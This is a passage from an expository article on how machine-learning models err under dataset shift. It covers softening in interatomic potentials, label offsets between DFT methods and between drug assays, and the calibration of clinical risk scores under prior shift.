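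The removed materials mostly resembled others still in the training data. When magnesium was removed from the JARVIS database, 76% of the magnesium compounds still lay in well-covered parts of the map. When oxygen was removed, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside the well-covered parts, and ALIGNN's predictions accounted for almost none of the variation in their energies. For the remaining oxygen compounds, the predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

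How well a model handles a missing element depends partly on how it represents elements. ALIGNN describes them by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so it can treat magnesium as similar to elements it was trained on. LLM-Prop, a language model, reads a text description of the crystal, in which the symbol for an unfamiliar element carries no such information. Its own-split error was good, but it was the worst model in most of the tests with a missing element.

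More data from the covered region does not fill a real gap and can make the errors there worse. Li and colleagues removed all hydrogen compounds from OQMD, another large materials database, and trained ALIGNN on increasing amounts of the rest. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials, the model's error on test materials without hydrogen kept falling, but its MAE on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. Its errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero when it was trained on 1% of the data, but spread out and shifted towards predictions that were too high when it was trained on all of it. Li and colleagues had not found the cause.

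### Potentials that are too soft

A dataset can include every element and still leave out most of the ways to arrange the atoms. The potential energy surface is the energy of a set of atoms as a function of their positions. It resembles a landscape with stable crystals at the bottoms of valleys. A DFT program finds a valley floor by relaxing the crystal, which means moving the atoms downhill in steps until the forces on them almost vanish. The Materials Project consists mostly of such relaxations, so a potential trained on them gets many examples from the valley floors and few from the slopes and passes.

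Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three potentials with this kind of training data: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. Developers call such potentials universal because they cover most of the periodic table. The tests involved arrangements of atoms that are rare in the training data:

| Quantity | Test set | Predictions compared with DFT |
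|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Almost all too low |
| Energy of a point defect, such as a missing atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest frequency at which the crystal vibrates | 229 materials | Too low for more than 90% |
| Energy barrier for a magnesium ion moving through a crystal | 470 paths | Mostly too low |

MACE-MP-0 had the smallest MAE for the barriers, 0.30 eV, and M3GNet the largest, 0.49 eV. The rate at which ions cross a barrier depends exponentially on its height, so at room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high. Someone looking for battery materials would then mistake slow ion conductors for fast ones.

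To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues defined a softening scale. For one material, they plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces and fitted a straight line:

predicted force ≈ s × DFT force

The slope s is the softening scale. A value of 1 means only random errors remain, and a value below 1 means the forces are systematically too weak.

A single atom on a spring shows how one flaw can affect all of these quantities. If the atom is a distance x from its resting point and the spring has stiffness k, then

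energy = ½kx², force = −kx, frequency ∝ √k

If a model learns a stiffness of sk instead of k, its energies and forces are multiplied by s and its frequencies by √s. With s = 0.86, the forces are 14% too weak and the frequencies about 7% too low. The softening is less even in real crystals, but the predicted values are still too small.

Deng and colleagues measured the slope s for 1,000 compounds absent from the potentials' training data, using ten arrangements of each compound from a simulation at 1,000 kelvin. For all three potentials, s was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of high-energy arrangements in the training data, which would push the errors in one direction for the reasons given earlier.

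### A correction from one configuration

If the forces are all too weak by about the same factor, a single number can correct them. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energy by a constant c, which also multiplies every force by c, and fitted c to one high-energy arrangement of a lithium compound, Li₂B₃PO₈. On 100 other arrangements of that compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965 and the MAE of the forces fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

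The correction removes almost all of the error in the slope but lowers the mean absolute error (MAE) by only about an eighth. Across the 1,000 compounds, a perfect slope correction would have lowered the MAE by about 15%. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements of the lithium compound did better, with an MAE of 0.125.

The constant also multiplies the total energy, so for a crystal at −6 eV per atom, a factor of 1.12 would shift the total by about 0.7 eV per atom. The correction is therefore suitable for comparing arrangements of the same atoms, but not for comparing different compounds.

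Further training on a small amount of new data is called fine-tuning, and its success depends on where the new data come from. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, adapted a MACE potential to a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved metal ions. The potential had been trained only on crystals. They collected new training data in two ways:

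- They ran five simulations with the original potential, calculated DFT labels for snapshots from them, and fine-tuned once on all the snapshots.
- They ran one simulation in five stages and fine-tuned after each stage, so that the improved potential produced the next snapshots.

Fine-tuning once and fine-tuning in stages used the same simulation time and up to 50 snapshots. On 22 separate test structures, the original potential had a root-mean-square energy error of 21.2 meV per atom. Fine-tuning once reduced it to 10.2, and fine-tuning in stages reduced it to 5.8. Force errors hardly differed between the methods.

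Wong and Yang explain the difference by the original potential's bias. Its simulations visit only the arrangements that its own flawed surface favours, so the new data have some of the same gaps as the old. After one round of fine-tuning, the simulation reached arrangements that the original potential had never visited, as shown by a narrower spread of bond lengths. The potentials fine-tuned only on the original's snapshots still predicted energies about 11 meV per atom too low in their own simulations, and some of those simulations contained chemical reactions that should not happen. The evidence comes from one liquid and a small test set, but it suggests that running a biased model is a poor way to find the gaps in its training data.

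### Broader training data

If missing arrangements cause softening, adding them to the training data should reduce it. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 118 million structures that Meta's researchers built partly for this purpose. They started from relaxed crystals in the Alexandria database, displaced the atoms at random, ran short DFT simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin, and relaxed some of the disturbed crystals again. The resulting forces cover a much wider range than those in MPtrj, the collection of Materials Project relaxations used to train CHGNet and MACE-MP-0.

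Barroso-Luque and colleagues measured softening in energies, forces and vibration frequencies. Across several model designs, potentials trained only on OMat24 showed less softening on all three measures than potentials trained on MPtrj. In one design, eSEN, the softening of vibration frequencies disappeared.

Developers fine-tune the most widely used versions on relaxation data computed with the Materials Project's DFT settings, because the main public benchmark uses those settings and they differ slightly from OMat24's. The fine-tuned versions kept most of the improvement in energies and forces, but some softening returned. For eSEN, the softening in predicted vibrations was stronger than in the version trained on MPtrj alone.

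Barroso-Luque and colleagues conclude that the relaxation data bring back some of the softening. This fits the coverage explanation well, because the final training data again come from near energy minima. Fine-tuning also changes the DFT settings, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but those changes are small and there is no obvious reason they would soften vibrations.

### Could symmetry be the cause?

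Nong, Zhu and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025). They tested nine potentials on about 153,000 crystals from the Materials Project. More than 90% of these crystals are in MPtrj, the dataset most of the potentials were trained on. They reasoned that if missing data caused the problem, it should not appear on these crystals.

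Each potential predicted every crystal's energy above the hull, which is how far its energy lies above that of the most stable combination of competing materials. It did this once for the crystal as relaxed by DFT and again after relaxing it further with the potential's own forces. The errors were small at first but often about twice as large after the further relaxation, when most were underpredictions.

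The increase depended on symmetry. Nong and colleagues define a crystal's symmetry degrees of freedom as

f = (free parameters of the lattice) + (average free coordinates per atomic site)

In calcium titanate, the three edge lengths of the repeating cell can vary but its angles are fixed. The four kinds of atomic site have 2, 0, 2 and 3 free coordinates, so f = 3 + 7/4 = 4.75. The value runs from 1 to 9, and a high value means low symmetry. These are MAEs for the energy above the hull, in meV per atom:

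| Potential | f below 5, before | f below 5, after | f of 5 or more, before | f of 5 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-MPtrj | 11 | 14 | 12 | 41 |
| eSEN-MPtrj | 12 | 17 | 13 | 52 |
| MACE | 23 | 31 | 24 | 66 |
| CHGNet | 31 | 38 | 34 | 72 |
| eSEN with OMat24 | 12 | 49 | 13 | 67 |

Nong and colleagues suspect that the models' designs don't take enough account of crystal symmetry. The pattern in the table is clear, but it has a simpler possible explanation. Relaxation only goes downhill. If a potential's forces are the exact derivative of its energy, relaxing a crystal can lower the predicted energy but never raise it. Any flaw in the surface near the DFT structure therefore makes the final energy lower. Symmetry blocks some of the directions in which atoms could move, so a crystal with low symmetry has more ways down. We would expect larger underpredictions for such crystals even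 from a model that handled symmetry perfectly. (Some of the nine potentials, including ORB-MPtrj, predict forces separately from the energy, so for them the argument holds only approximately.)

The other evidence against the coverage explanation is mixed. Training data can include a crystal without the slopes around it, and relaxation moves the atoms onto those slopes. Nong and colleagues also fine-tuned CHGNet on low-symmetry crystals, which did not help, but the fine-tuning data came from MPtrj, so the test added no new high-energy arrangements. They calculated the correlation between symmetry and error only for crystals with errors of at least 200 meV per atom, so it may not hold for the rest.

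Their best evidence is the bottom row of the table, where the version of eSEN trained on OMat24's disturbed structures shows more error growth during relaxation than the version trained without them. Nong and colleagues trace part of this to energies that are too low for some pure elements, which distort the comparison for every compound containing those elements. Even so, broad coverage alone evidently does not guarantee a good relaxation.

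Deng and colleagues compared forces on fixed high-energy arrangements of atoms. Adding such arrangements to the training data reduced the error, which directly supports the coverage explanation in this case. Nong and colleagues instead measured energies after the potential had moved the atoms. Symmetry predicts well which crystals will have errors in this second test, but nobody has shown that building more symmetry into a potential fixes them.

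### Model design and the potentials of 2026

Coverage is also not the only thing that determines how soft a potential is. Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics*, a public ranking, compares predictions of how well 103 crystals conduct heat. Potentials that are too soft tend to predict this too low. The signed error in the ranking runs from −2 to 2, where 0 is perfect. These are values from July 2026:

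| Potential | Training data | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | MPtrj | −1.682 |
| MACE-MP-0 | MPtrj | −0.284 |
| eSEN | MPtrj | −0.113 |
| DPA-4.0.1-Pro | MPtrj | −0.034 |
| EquiformerV3 | MPtrj | +0.028 |
| eSEN | MPtrj, OMat24 and Alexandria | −0.051 |
| EquiformerV3 | MPtrj, OMat24 and Alexandria | −0.002 |

The first five potentials were trained on the same data, yet their errors range from severe underprediction to slight overprediction. Better designs have removed most of the tendency to underpredict without new data. But heat conduction depends on small vibrations around the energy minimum, where MPtrj has plenty of examples, so these results provide little evidence about surfaces or migration barriers.

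Model size matters as well. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that, on disturbed, high-energy structures, the largest potentials in the NequIP family predicted forces at 98% of their DFT strength, while a small one trained on the same broad data predicted them at 86%. In that comparison, size had a larger effect than the choice of training data. Deng and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2024, when MACE-MP-0, by far the largest of their three potentials, was also less soft than the others.

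In late November 2026, the top fifteen potentials on Matbench Discovery's main leaderboard were all trained on OMat24 and relaxation data. The leader, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, was also trained on vibration data. Its MAE for the energy above the hull was 17 meV per atom, compared with 63 for CHGNet. Behler and colleagues still call the word "universal" aspirational, because many applications need fine-tuning. They add that many others don't, since a potential's error relative to DFT is often smaller than DFT's error relative to experiments.

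A model can predict energies and forces well and still get other properties wrong. *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes simulations that melt a material and cool it quickly to form a glass. It found that a potential called UPET matched DFT forces almost perfectly but overestimated the pressure by about 8 gigapascals on average. The simulated material then expanded in a way that real material would not. NequIP had the same problem. Fine-tuning aimed at the pressure improved UPET's predictions.

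Large errors also remain outside the range of the training data. In *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck and Marques (2026) tested five published potentials on compressed crystals. At 25 gigapascals, about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, the five agreed to within 0.012 eV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, their errors were between 0.4 and 5 eV per atom. They then trained a new potential, Tuga-FF, on data that included high pressures, and its error at 150 gigapascals was 0.021 eV per atom. Tuga-FF also has its own design, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement.

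## What happens when two datasets label the same thing differently?

A model can reproduce its training labels perfectly and still score badly on a dataset that labels the same items differently. Koker, Gangan and colleagues (2026), in *PFT*, describe a likely case involving two collections of crystal energies. Both contain energies computed with PBE, the functional used for most of the Materials Project's data, and they share 9,868 materials. The two energies for the same material differed by 31.6 meV per atom on average, and by as much as 1.5 eV per atom in a few cases. An earlier benchmark tested several interatomic potentials on one of the collections and reported an energy error of about 30 meV per atom for all of them. Koker and colleagues suspect that the difference in labels caused this error. A potential that had learned the other collection's energies exactly would have scored about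 the same.

A simple inequality shows how much a disagreement between labels can hide. Let D be the mean absolute difference between two datasets' labels for the same items, and let m be a model's MAE on those items when the source's labels are the standard. Then

|D − m| ≤ MAE against the target's labels ≤ D + m

With D = 31.6 and m = 10, the measured error can be anything from 21.6 to 41.6. A second model with m = 5 has half the error on the task it was trained for, but its measured error could still be higher than the first model's.

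### Constant, proportional and item-dependent offsets

Whether a label offset can be removed depends on how it varies between items. Suppose three items have labels of 10, 20 and 30 in the source dataset, and a model predicts these labels exactly. The table shows three ways the target dataset's labels could be higher.

| Target's labels | Signed errors | After adding the best constant | After also fitting a slope |
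|---|---|---|---|
| 2 higher for every item | −2, −2, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10% higher | −1, −2, −3 | +1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Higher by 1, 4 and 1 | −1, −4, −1 | +1, −2, +1 | +1, −2, +1 |

The MAE is 2 and the mean signed error is −2 in every row, so the cases can't be distinguished by these two numbers. A constant correction removes the first offset, and a linear correction removes the second. Removing the third requires information in the input that predicts which items have the larger offset. The offset between QM9 and PC9 had a large constant part and a smaller part that varied between molecules.

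### Energies with different zero points

*Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the energies from two DFT methods for about 35,000 materials. The first method, PBE with some corrections, supplies the labels for most universal potentials. The second, r²SCAN, is a newer functional that takes more computation and is usually more accurate. The total energies differ by 0 to 70 eV per atom. The potentials are accurate to about 0.03 eV per atom, so the largest differences are more than 2,000 times their error.

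Most of this difference has no physical meaning. A DFT total energy is measured from a zero that depends on the method, much as two maps can measure heights from different sea levels. Only differences between energies are measurable. If a change of method shifts the total energy by one fixed amount per oxygen atom and another per iron atom, the shifts cancel in the energy of any chemical reaction, because a reaction doesn't change the number of atoms of each element.

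The usual remedy is to fit one reference energy μ for each element by least squares. If E_i is the energy per atom of structure i, and c_ie is the share of its atoms that belong to element e, the fit minimises

Σ_i ( E_i − Σ_e c_ie μ_e )²

and the solution is

μ = (AᵀA)⁻¹ AᵀE

where A is the table of shares, with one row for each structure. Huang, Deng and colleagues fitted these reference energies separately for each method and subtracted them. The correlation between the two methods' energies rose from 0.09 to 0.93.

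With only two elements, the fit is a straight line. Take a metal M and oxygen, and suppose that the second method's zero is 10 eV higher for each metal atom and 4 eV higher for each oxygen atom. Suppose also that the methods really disagree about the bonding in one compound, MO, by −0.3 eV per atom. These are the differences between the methods, in eV per atom:

| Compound | Share of oxygen | From the zero points | Real difference | Total | Fitted | Left over |
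|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₃O | 0.25 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.4 | +0.1 |
| MO | 0.50 | 7.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 | −0.2 |
| MO₃ | 0.75 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | +0.1 |

The best-fit line through the totals gives 9.9 eV for the metal and 3.9 eV for oxygen. This fit reduces differences of several electronvolts to 0.2 eV or less, but it also removes a third of the real disagreement about MO and creates small disagreements about two compounds on which the methods agreed.

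The fit can completely hide a real difference between the methods. If they disagreed by −0.4 eV for every oxygen atom in every compound, the totals would be 8.4, 6.8 and 5.2, which lie exactly on a line, so the fit would leave no residual. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that this kind of correction removes the difference in zero points and cannot absorb errors that depend on the arrangement of the atoms, but can absorb the part of a real error that is proportional to composition.

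### A real two-element case

In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) tested 26 potentials on zirconia (ZrO₂) in shapes from bulk crystal to wires one atom thick. They fitted one constant for zirconium and one for oxygen on 9,331 structures, which reduced the root-mean-square energy error for 25 of the 26 potentials. CHGNet's error fell from 369 to 55 meV per atom.

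CHGNet's fitted constants were +2.132 eV for each zirconium atom and −0.516 eV for each oxygen atom. In zirconia they combine to

(2.132 − 2 × 0.516) / 3 = +0.37 eV per atom

which is almost exactly the size of the original error. CHGNet's predictions were therefore too low by nearly the same amount everywhere. The separate constants mean much less than their combination. If every structure had exactly two oxygen atoms for each zirconium atom, any pair of constants with the same combination would fit equally well. Only structures with a different ratio, such as the oxygen-deficient wires in this dataset, can separate the two. It would be unwise to apply the +2.132 to pure zirconium.

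The offset probably comes from an adjustment that the Materials Project makes to improve agreement with experiment. It lowers the energies of oxides by 0.687 eV for each oxygen atom, and CHGNet was trained on the adjusted energies. In zirconia, where two thirds of the atoms are oxygen, the adjustment is 0.46 eV per atom. Without it, CHGNet's predictions would be about 0.09 eV per atom too high. The constants for MACE-MP-0 imply that its predictions are 0.10 eV per atom too high, so the two potentials would nearly agree.

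### An offset can also spoil training

The offset does more harm when developers take a potential trained on data from one method and continue training it on data from another. Huang, Deng and colleagues tried several ways of transferring CHGNet from PBE to r²SCAN. The table lists the MAEs on r²SCAN test structures. Its last column gives the error in a compound's energy relative to competing phases, and that energy determines whether the compound is stable.

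| Training | Energy (meV/atom) | Force (meV/Å) | Relative energy (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On r²SCAN only | 27 | 45 | 37 |
| On PBE first, keeping PBE's reference energies | 26 | 52 | 39 |
| On PBE first, with reference energies adjusted during training | 26 | 54 | 41 |
| On PBE first, then switching to r²SCAN's reference energies | 17 | 38 | 24 |

Without refitted reference energies, the earlier training on PBE barely improved energies and made the forces worse. A constant shift in energy doesn't change any force, so the damage must have come from the later training on r²SCAN. The huge initial errors produced network updates at least ten times larger than with refitted references, and these probably overwrote much of what the network had learned. When the references were refitted first, a model trained on 1,000 r²SCAN structures outperformed one trained from scratch on more than 10,000.

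### What remains after the fit

Some of the difference between PBE and r²SCAN is real and concentrated in certain elements. Huang, Deng and colleagues identified these elements by training decision trees to predict the difference in formation energy from composition alone. The most important were eight metals (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten) and several non-metals, including oxygen, fluorine, sulphur and chlorine.

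Much of the non-metals' importance came from the Materials Project's adjustments. When the researchers used unadjusted energies, only oxygen and fluorine still stood out among them. The eight metals also remained important. For these metals, the Materials Project adds a term called the Hubbard U to calculations on oxides and fluorides, but not to calculations on the pure metal or its alloys. An iron atom in an oxide therefore has a different offset from one in an alloy, and one constant for iron cannot fit both. (The ranking shows which elements help to predict the difference, not how large it is for each, and it favours common elements such as oxygen.)

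Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets*, measured the remaining difference on 380,190 arrangements of atoms with energies from both methods. They calculated formation energies using each method's own values for the pure elements, which removes the arbitrary zero points. The methods still differed by an average of 107 meV per atom and a maximum of 1.96 eV. The average difference was 181 meV per atom for ionic compounds, 73 for metallic ones and 62 for covalent ones.

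They then trained a graph neural network to predict this difference from the crystal structure. Adding the network's output to a PBE energy gives an estimate of the r²SCAN energy, which was off by 14.3 meV per atom on held-out structures. Most of the item-dependent offset is therefore predictable from the input, at least for structures like those in the training data. The test structures were a random split of the same dataset, so the error could be larger on another collection.

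The corrected energies had a small average error but still misclassified the stability of some compounds. In six two-element systems, such as iron–oxygen, PBE and r²SCAN gave different stability results for eight compounds. The correction reproduced the r²SCAN result for six of them. But Huang, Lu and colleagues also list six compounds that the corrected energies misclassify. At most two of these can come from the original eight, so the correction must have introduced at least four new errors. Some of the misclassified compounds were close to the stability limit, but the corrected energies made MoCl₄ stable even though it is 116 meV per atom above the limit in r²SCAN.

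### Drug potency in different assays

Laboratory measurements have the same problem without a formula for the labels. An assay is a laboratory test, here of how strongly a compound blocks a protein. One common measure is IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity. Another is Ki, which describes how tightly the compound binds. Lower values mean a more potent compound in both cases. *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* (2013) explains that IC50 depends on the assay while Ki in principle does not. For a compound that competes with an enzyme's normal substrate, the standard relation is

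IC50 = Ki × (1 + [S]/Km)

where [S] is the concentration of the substrate and Km is the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed. A laboratory that sets [S] equal to Km gets an IC50 of twice Ki, and one that sets it to nine times Km gets ten times Ki. Chemists usually work with the logarithm of potency, and on that scale the two laboratories differ by 0.7 for every such compound. This is a constant offset, although neither made a mistake.

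Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, measured the size of such disagreements in ChEMBL, a public database of results from the drug literature. They compared the logarithms of values from pairs of assays that had tested the same compound against the same protein. A difference of 0.3 is a factor of two, about what experimental error alone would produce, and a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. Under minimal curation, they removed only pairs of identical values, which are probably copies, and pairs that differed by exactly 3, which are probably copies with the wrong unit. Under maximal curation, they also required the recorded conditions of the two assays to match and excluded mutant proteins and pairs of assays from the same paper.

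*Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability* (2025) extends the comparison to pairs of related compounds. It asks whether two assays agree about the difference in potency between compounds A and B, even if they disagree about each one. The table combines the results:

| Measure and curation | Shared compounds | Single values differ by more than 2× | By more than 10× | A–B differences disagree by more than 2× | By more than 10× |
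|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, minimal | 38,022 | 64% | 27% | 54% | 12% |
| IC50, maximal | 340 | 48% | 13% | 34% | 6% |
| Ki, minimal | 7,734 | 67% | 30% | 56% | 18% |
| Ki, maximal | 2,434 | 69% | 32% | 62% | 43% |
| Ki, maximal, suspect assays removed | 115 | 58% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

Carefully matching conditions halved the share of tenfold disagreements for IC50 but discarded 99% of the data. Ki values agreed no better than IC50 values, which surprised Landrum and Riniker, and maximal curation made the agreement between Ki values slightly worse. They traced this to 32 assays of one protein, human carbonic anhydrase I. The assays shared a corresponding author and often gave inconsistent values for the same compounds. The original papers did not contain enough information to explain the inconsistency, and no automatic check of recorded conditions would have found it. Removing 239 assays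 with many of the same compounds improved the agreement.

The results for pairs show that much of the disagreement over IC50 is an offset rather than random noise. Under minimal curation, two assays typically differed by 0.50 on the log scale for a single compound. If these differences were independent from one compound to the next, subtracting two of them would raise the typical value to 0.50 × √2 = 0.71. It actually fell to 0.33. If the differences are roughly normal, with variance b² from an offset shared by both compounds and s² from everything else, then

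2s² / (b² + s²) = (0.33 / 0.50)² = 0.44

and the shared offset accounts for about 78% of the variance. This is a rough figure, and because the paired compounds have similar structures, it includes offsets that depend on structure as well as constant ones. For Ki under maximal curation with the suspect assays still included, tenfold disagreements are instead more common for pairs (43%) than for single values (32%). Inconsistent records of that kind do not cancel.

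Some offsets between laboratories are close to constant. *Development and Qualification of a Pseudotyped Virus‐Based Microneutralisation Assay* describes a test for influenza D antibodies that gave slightly lower IC50 values in a second laboratory. The distortion was moderate but constant, and the likely cause was a different reagent for producing the light signal.

*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* merged Ki and IC50 values after excluding 49 compounds for which the two differed by more than a factor of ten. Compounds with only one kind of measurement can have equally large offsets, but this rule cannot detect them. ChEMBL has begun to address the problem when data are deposited. *Integrating artificial intelligence and manual curation to enhance bioassay annotations in ChEMBL* introduces a field in which depositors can mark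 assays that used the same set-up, though only one project has filled it in so far.

Datasets of other drug properties also disagree. *AssayInspector*, a PyPI package for checking molecular datasets before merging them, accompanies an analysis of public data on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs. Its developers found significant misalignments between sources, including widely used benchmarks, and warn that these misalignments often make predictions less accurate.

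Merging datasets does not always cause widespread label conflicts. *Metabolite Identification Data in Drug Discovery, Part 2* compares two datasets that mark which atoms of a drug the body's enzymes alter. The datasets disagree about some drugs, such as capromorelin, which was tested in human liver cells for one and in live rats for the other. But of the 797 kinds of atomic surroundings that occur in both datasets, only 100 had less consistent labels after merging.

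### Human annotators

The instructions given to human annotators are part of the labelling procedure. If one team tells its annotators to mark every visible car and another tells them to skip cars that are mostly hidden, a detector that follows the first rule perfectly will produce false alarms on the second team's images, but no missed cars.

Changes to other parts of the procedure can have a similar effect. In the ImageNet replication described earlier, the second group's average selection frequencies were higher than the first group's by about 14 points for the original photographs and 8 for the new ones, probably because the second group collected ratings differently. The two studies disagree about which set of photographs has the higher average, so adding a constant to one study's frequencies would not reconcile them.

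### Neither label has to be the true one

When two datasets label the same thing differently, a model's error on the target dataset reflects the difference between the labelling procedures as well as the model's own mistakes. The target dataset's labels are not necessarily correct. Nobody can tell from the published papers which carbonic anhydrase measurements to trust, and the right label for a hidden car depends on what the detector is for.

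The two DFT methods are easier to judge because both can be compared with experiment. For 1,234 compounds, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that PBE formation energies differed from measured ones by 164 meV per atom on average, and r²SCAN energies by 87 meV per atom. On their paired structures, a potential that reproduced r²SCAN perfectly would have an error of 107 meV per atom against PBE labels, even though its predictions would usually be closer to experiment than those labels. A potential that reproduced PBE perfectly would have the same error against r²SCAN labels, but that error would be mostly due to its training data.

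## Do classifiers show the same one-sided errors?

Classifiers make one-sided errors too. Many output a probability, such as a 20% risk of a heart attack, and the label is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The mean signed error is therefore the average predicted risk minus the share of people who had the event.

*SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* describes how a cardiovascular risk calculator built on a Norwegian cohort performed on 4,626 older people in France. The average predicted ten-year risk was 14.04%, but the observed rate was 10.55%, so the mean signed error was +3.5 percentage points. Medical papers usually give the ratio of observed to expected events instead, which here is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the predictions were too high.

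If a threshold turns the risks into yes/no answers, a positive mean signed error means that false alarms outnumber misses. This is not always a fault. Screening programmes choose low thresholds because missing a disease is usually worse than rechecking a healthy person. The excess of false alarms suggests a transfer problem only if the same threshold gave a different balance of false alarms and misses on the source dataset.

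### Why a good ranking can hide the error

The most common measure of a risk model is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same even though the model now predicts half as many events. To detect that error, we must check calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match the observed frequencies.

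*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, illustrates the danger of one-sided errors with two hypothetical models. The first has an AUC of 0.78 and predicts risks accurately, while the second has an AUC of 0.9 but adds 10 percentage points to every low risk. If doctors intervene when the predicted risk is above 10%, those using the second model would treat a patient whose true risk is 0.1%, because the model predicts 10.1%. The review found that developers had assessed calibration for only about a third of the models in use.

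### When positives become rarer

Prior shift produces this kind of error. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Let π_S be the share of positives in the source dataset and π_T the share in the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item x from the source is positive are

source odds = [ p(x | 1) / p(x | 0) ] × [ π_S / (1 − π_S) ]

In prior shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so the first factor has the same value in the target. Only the second factor changes, which gives

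target odds = source odds × [ π_T / (1 − π_T) ] / [ π_S / (1 − π_S) ]

Suppose 30% of the cases are positive in the source and 5% in the target. The odds then need multiplying by

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 0.123

A score of 50% has odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.123, which gives a probability of 0.123 / 1.123, or about 11%. A score of 20% becomes 3%, and a score of 90% becomes 53%. Prior shift acts like a constant offset in log-odds, so the correction subtracts 2.1 from the log-odds of every prediction and doesn't change their ranking.

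The effect on false alarms and misses is easiest to see with counts. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, and we apply it to 1,000 items from each dataset:

| | Source (30% positive) | Target (5% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
| Misses | 60 | 10 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flagged items that are positive | 77% | 30% |
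| Share of other items that are positive | 9% | 1% |

False alarms and misses are nearly equal in number in the source, but the target has more than nine false alarms for every miss. If the model gives every flagged item a risk of 77% and every other item 9%, it is perfectly calibrated on the source, but on the target its average prediction is 18% when the true rate is 5%. The formula changes 77% to 30% and 9% to 1%, the correct values for the target.

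### When the cases themselves differ

The formula assumes that positives look the same in both datasets, and that negatives do too. If so, a fixed threshold should catch the same share of positives in both datasets and wrongly flag the same share of negatives.

Suppose instead that the target's positives are milder, and the threshold catches only 20 of the 50. Of the 115 flagged items, 17% are now positive, but the formula still predicts 30%. Of the other 885, 3.4% are positive, but the formula predicts 1.2%. The corrected predictions average 4.4%, close to the true rate of 5%, so the mean signed error would hardly reflect the errors in the two groups.

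The formula also fails if positives are rarer only because the inputs have changed (covariate shift). Suppose a model predicts the right risk of death at every age. A hospital with younger patients has fewer deaths, but the model already gives those patients lower risks, so multiplying the odds would correct for the same difference twice. A difference in rates between two datasets therefore doesn't justify the correction by itself.

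*Is This Calculator Broken?* (Fernandes and Bade, 2025) discusses a test of four calculators that estimate the risk that a lung nodule, a small spot on a chest scan, is cancer. Of the 1,518 patients in the test, 72% had cancer. The Brock and Mayo Clinic calculators were developed on data in which only 5.5% and 23% of patients had cancer, and both were poorly calibrated in the test. The other two were developed on data with cancer rates of 53% and 54%, and they were better calibrated. The Mayo calculator still had the highest AUC of the four, 0.74, which means it was the best at ranking patients with cancer above those without it.

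Under pure prior shift, a Brock score of 10% should be corrected to 83% in this clinic, and a Mayo score of 10% to 49%. Those corrections are probably too large. The patients were referred, and Fernandes and Bade think it likely that another doctor had already assessed their risk. Harmless nodules that reach a specialist tend to look more suspicious than most of the harmless nodules used to develop the calculators. If the referring doctors had relied only on the calculator's inputs, referral would be covariate shift and no correction would be needed. If they also used other information, the calculator's predictions would be too low, but by less than the formula implies.

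### Clinical risk scores in other hospitals

Researchers who test a clinical model on new patients often fit a line on the log-odds scale:

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

Here a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Prior shift changes only a. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too spread out, with high ones too high relative to low ones.

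A large recent example is the SMS-ICU score, which predicts deaths among intensive care patients from seven items such as age, blood pressure and breathing support. Tracy, Fazla and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use*, tested a version that earlier researchers had adapted to Brazilian patients. The main analysis covered 447,350 admissions in seven registries. The average predictions below follow from the observed death rates and the ratios of observed to expected deaths:

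| Registry | AUC | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Calibration slope | Patients given drugs to support blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
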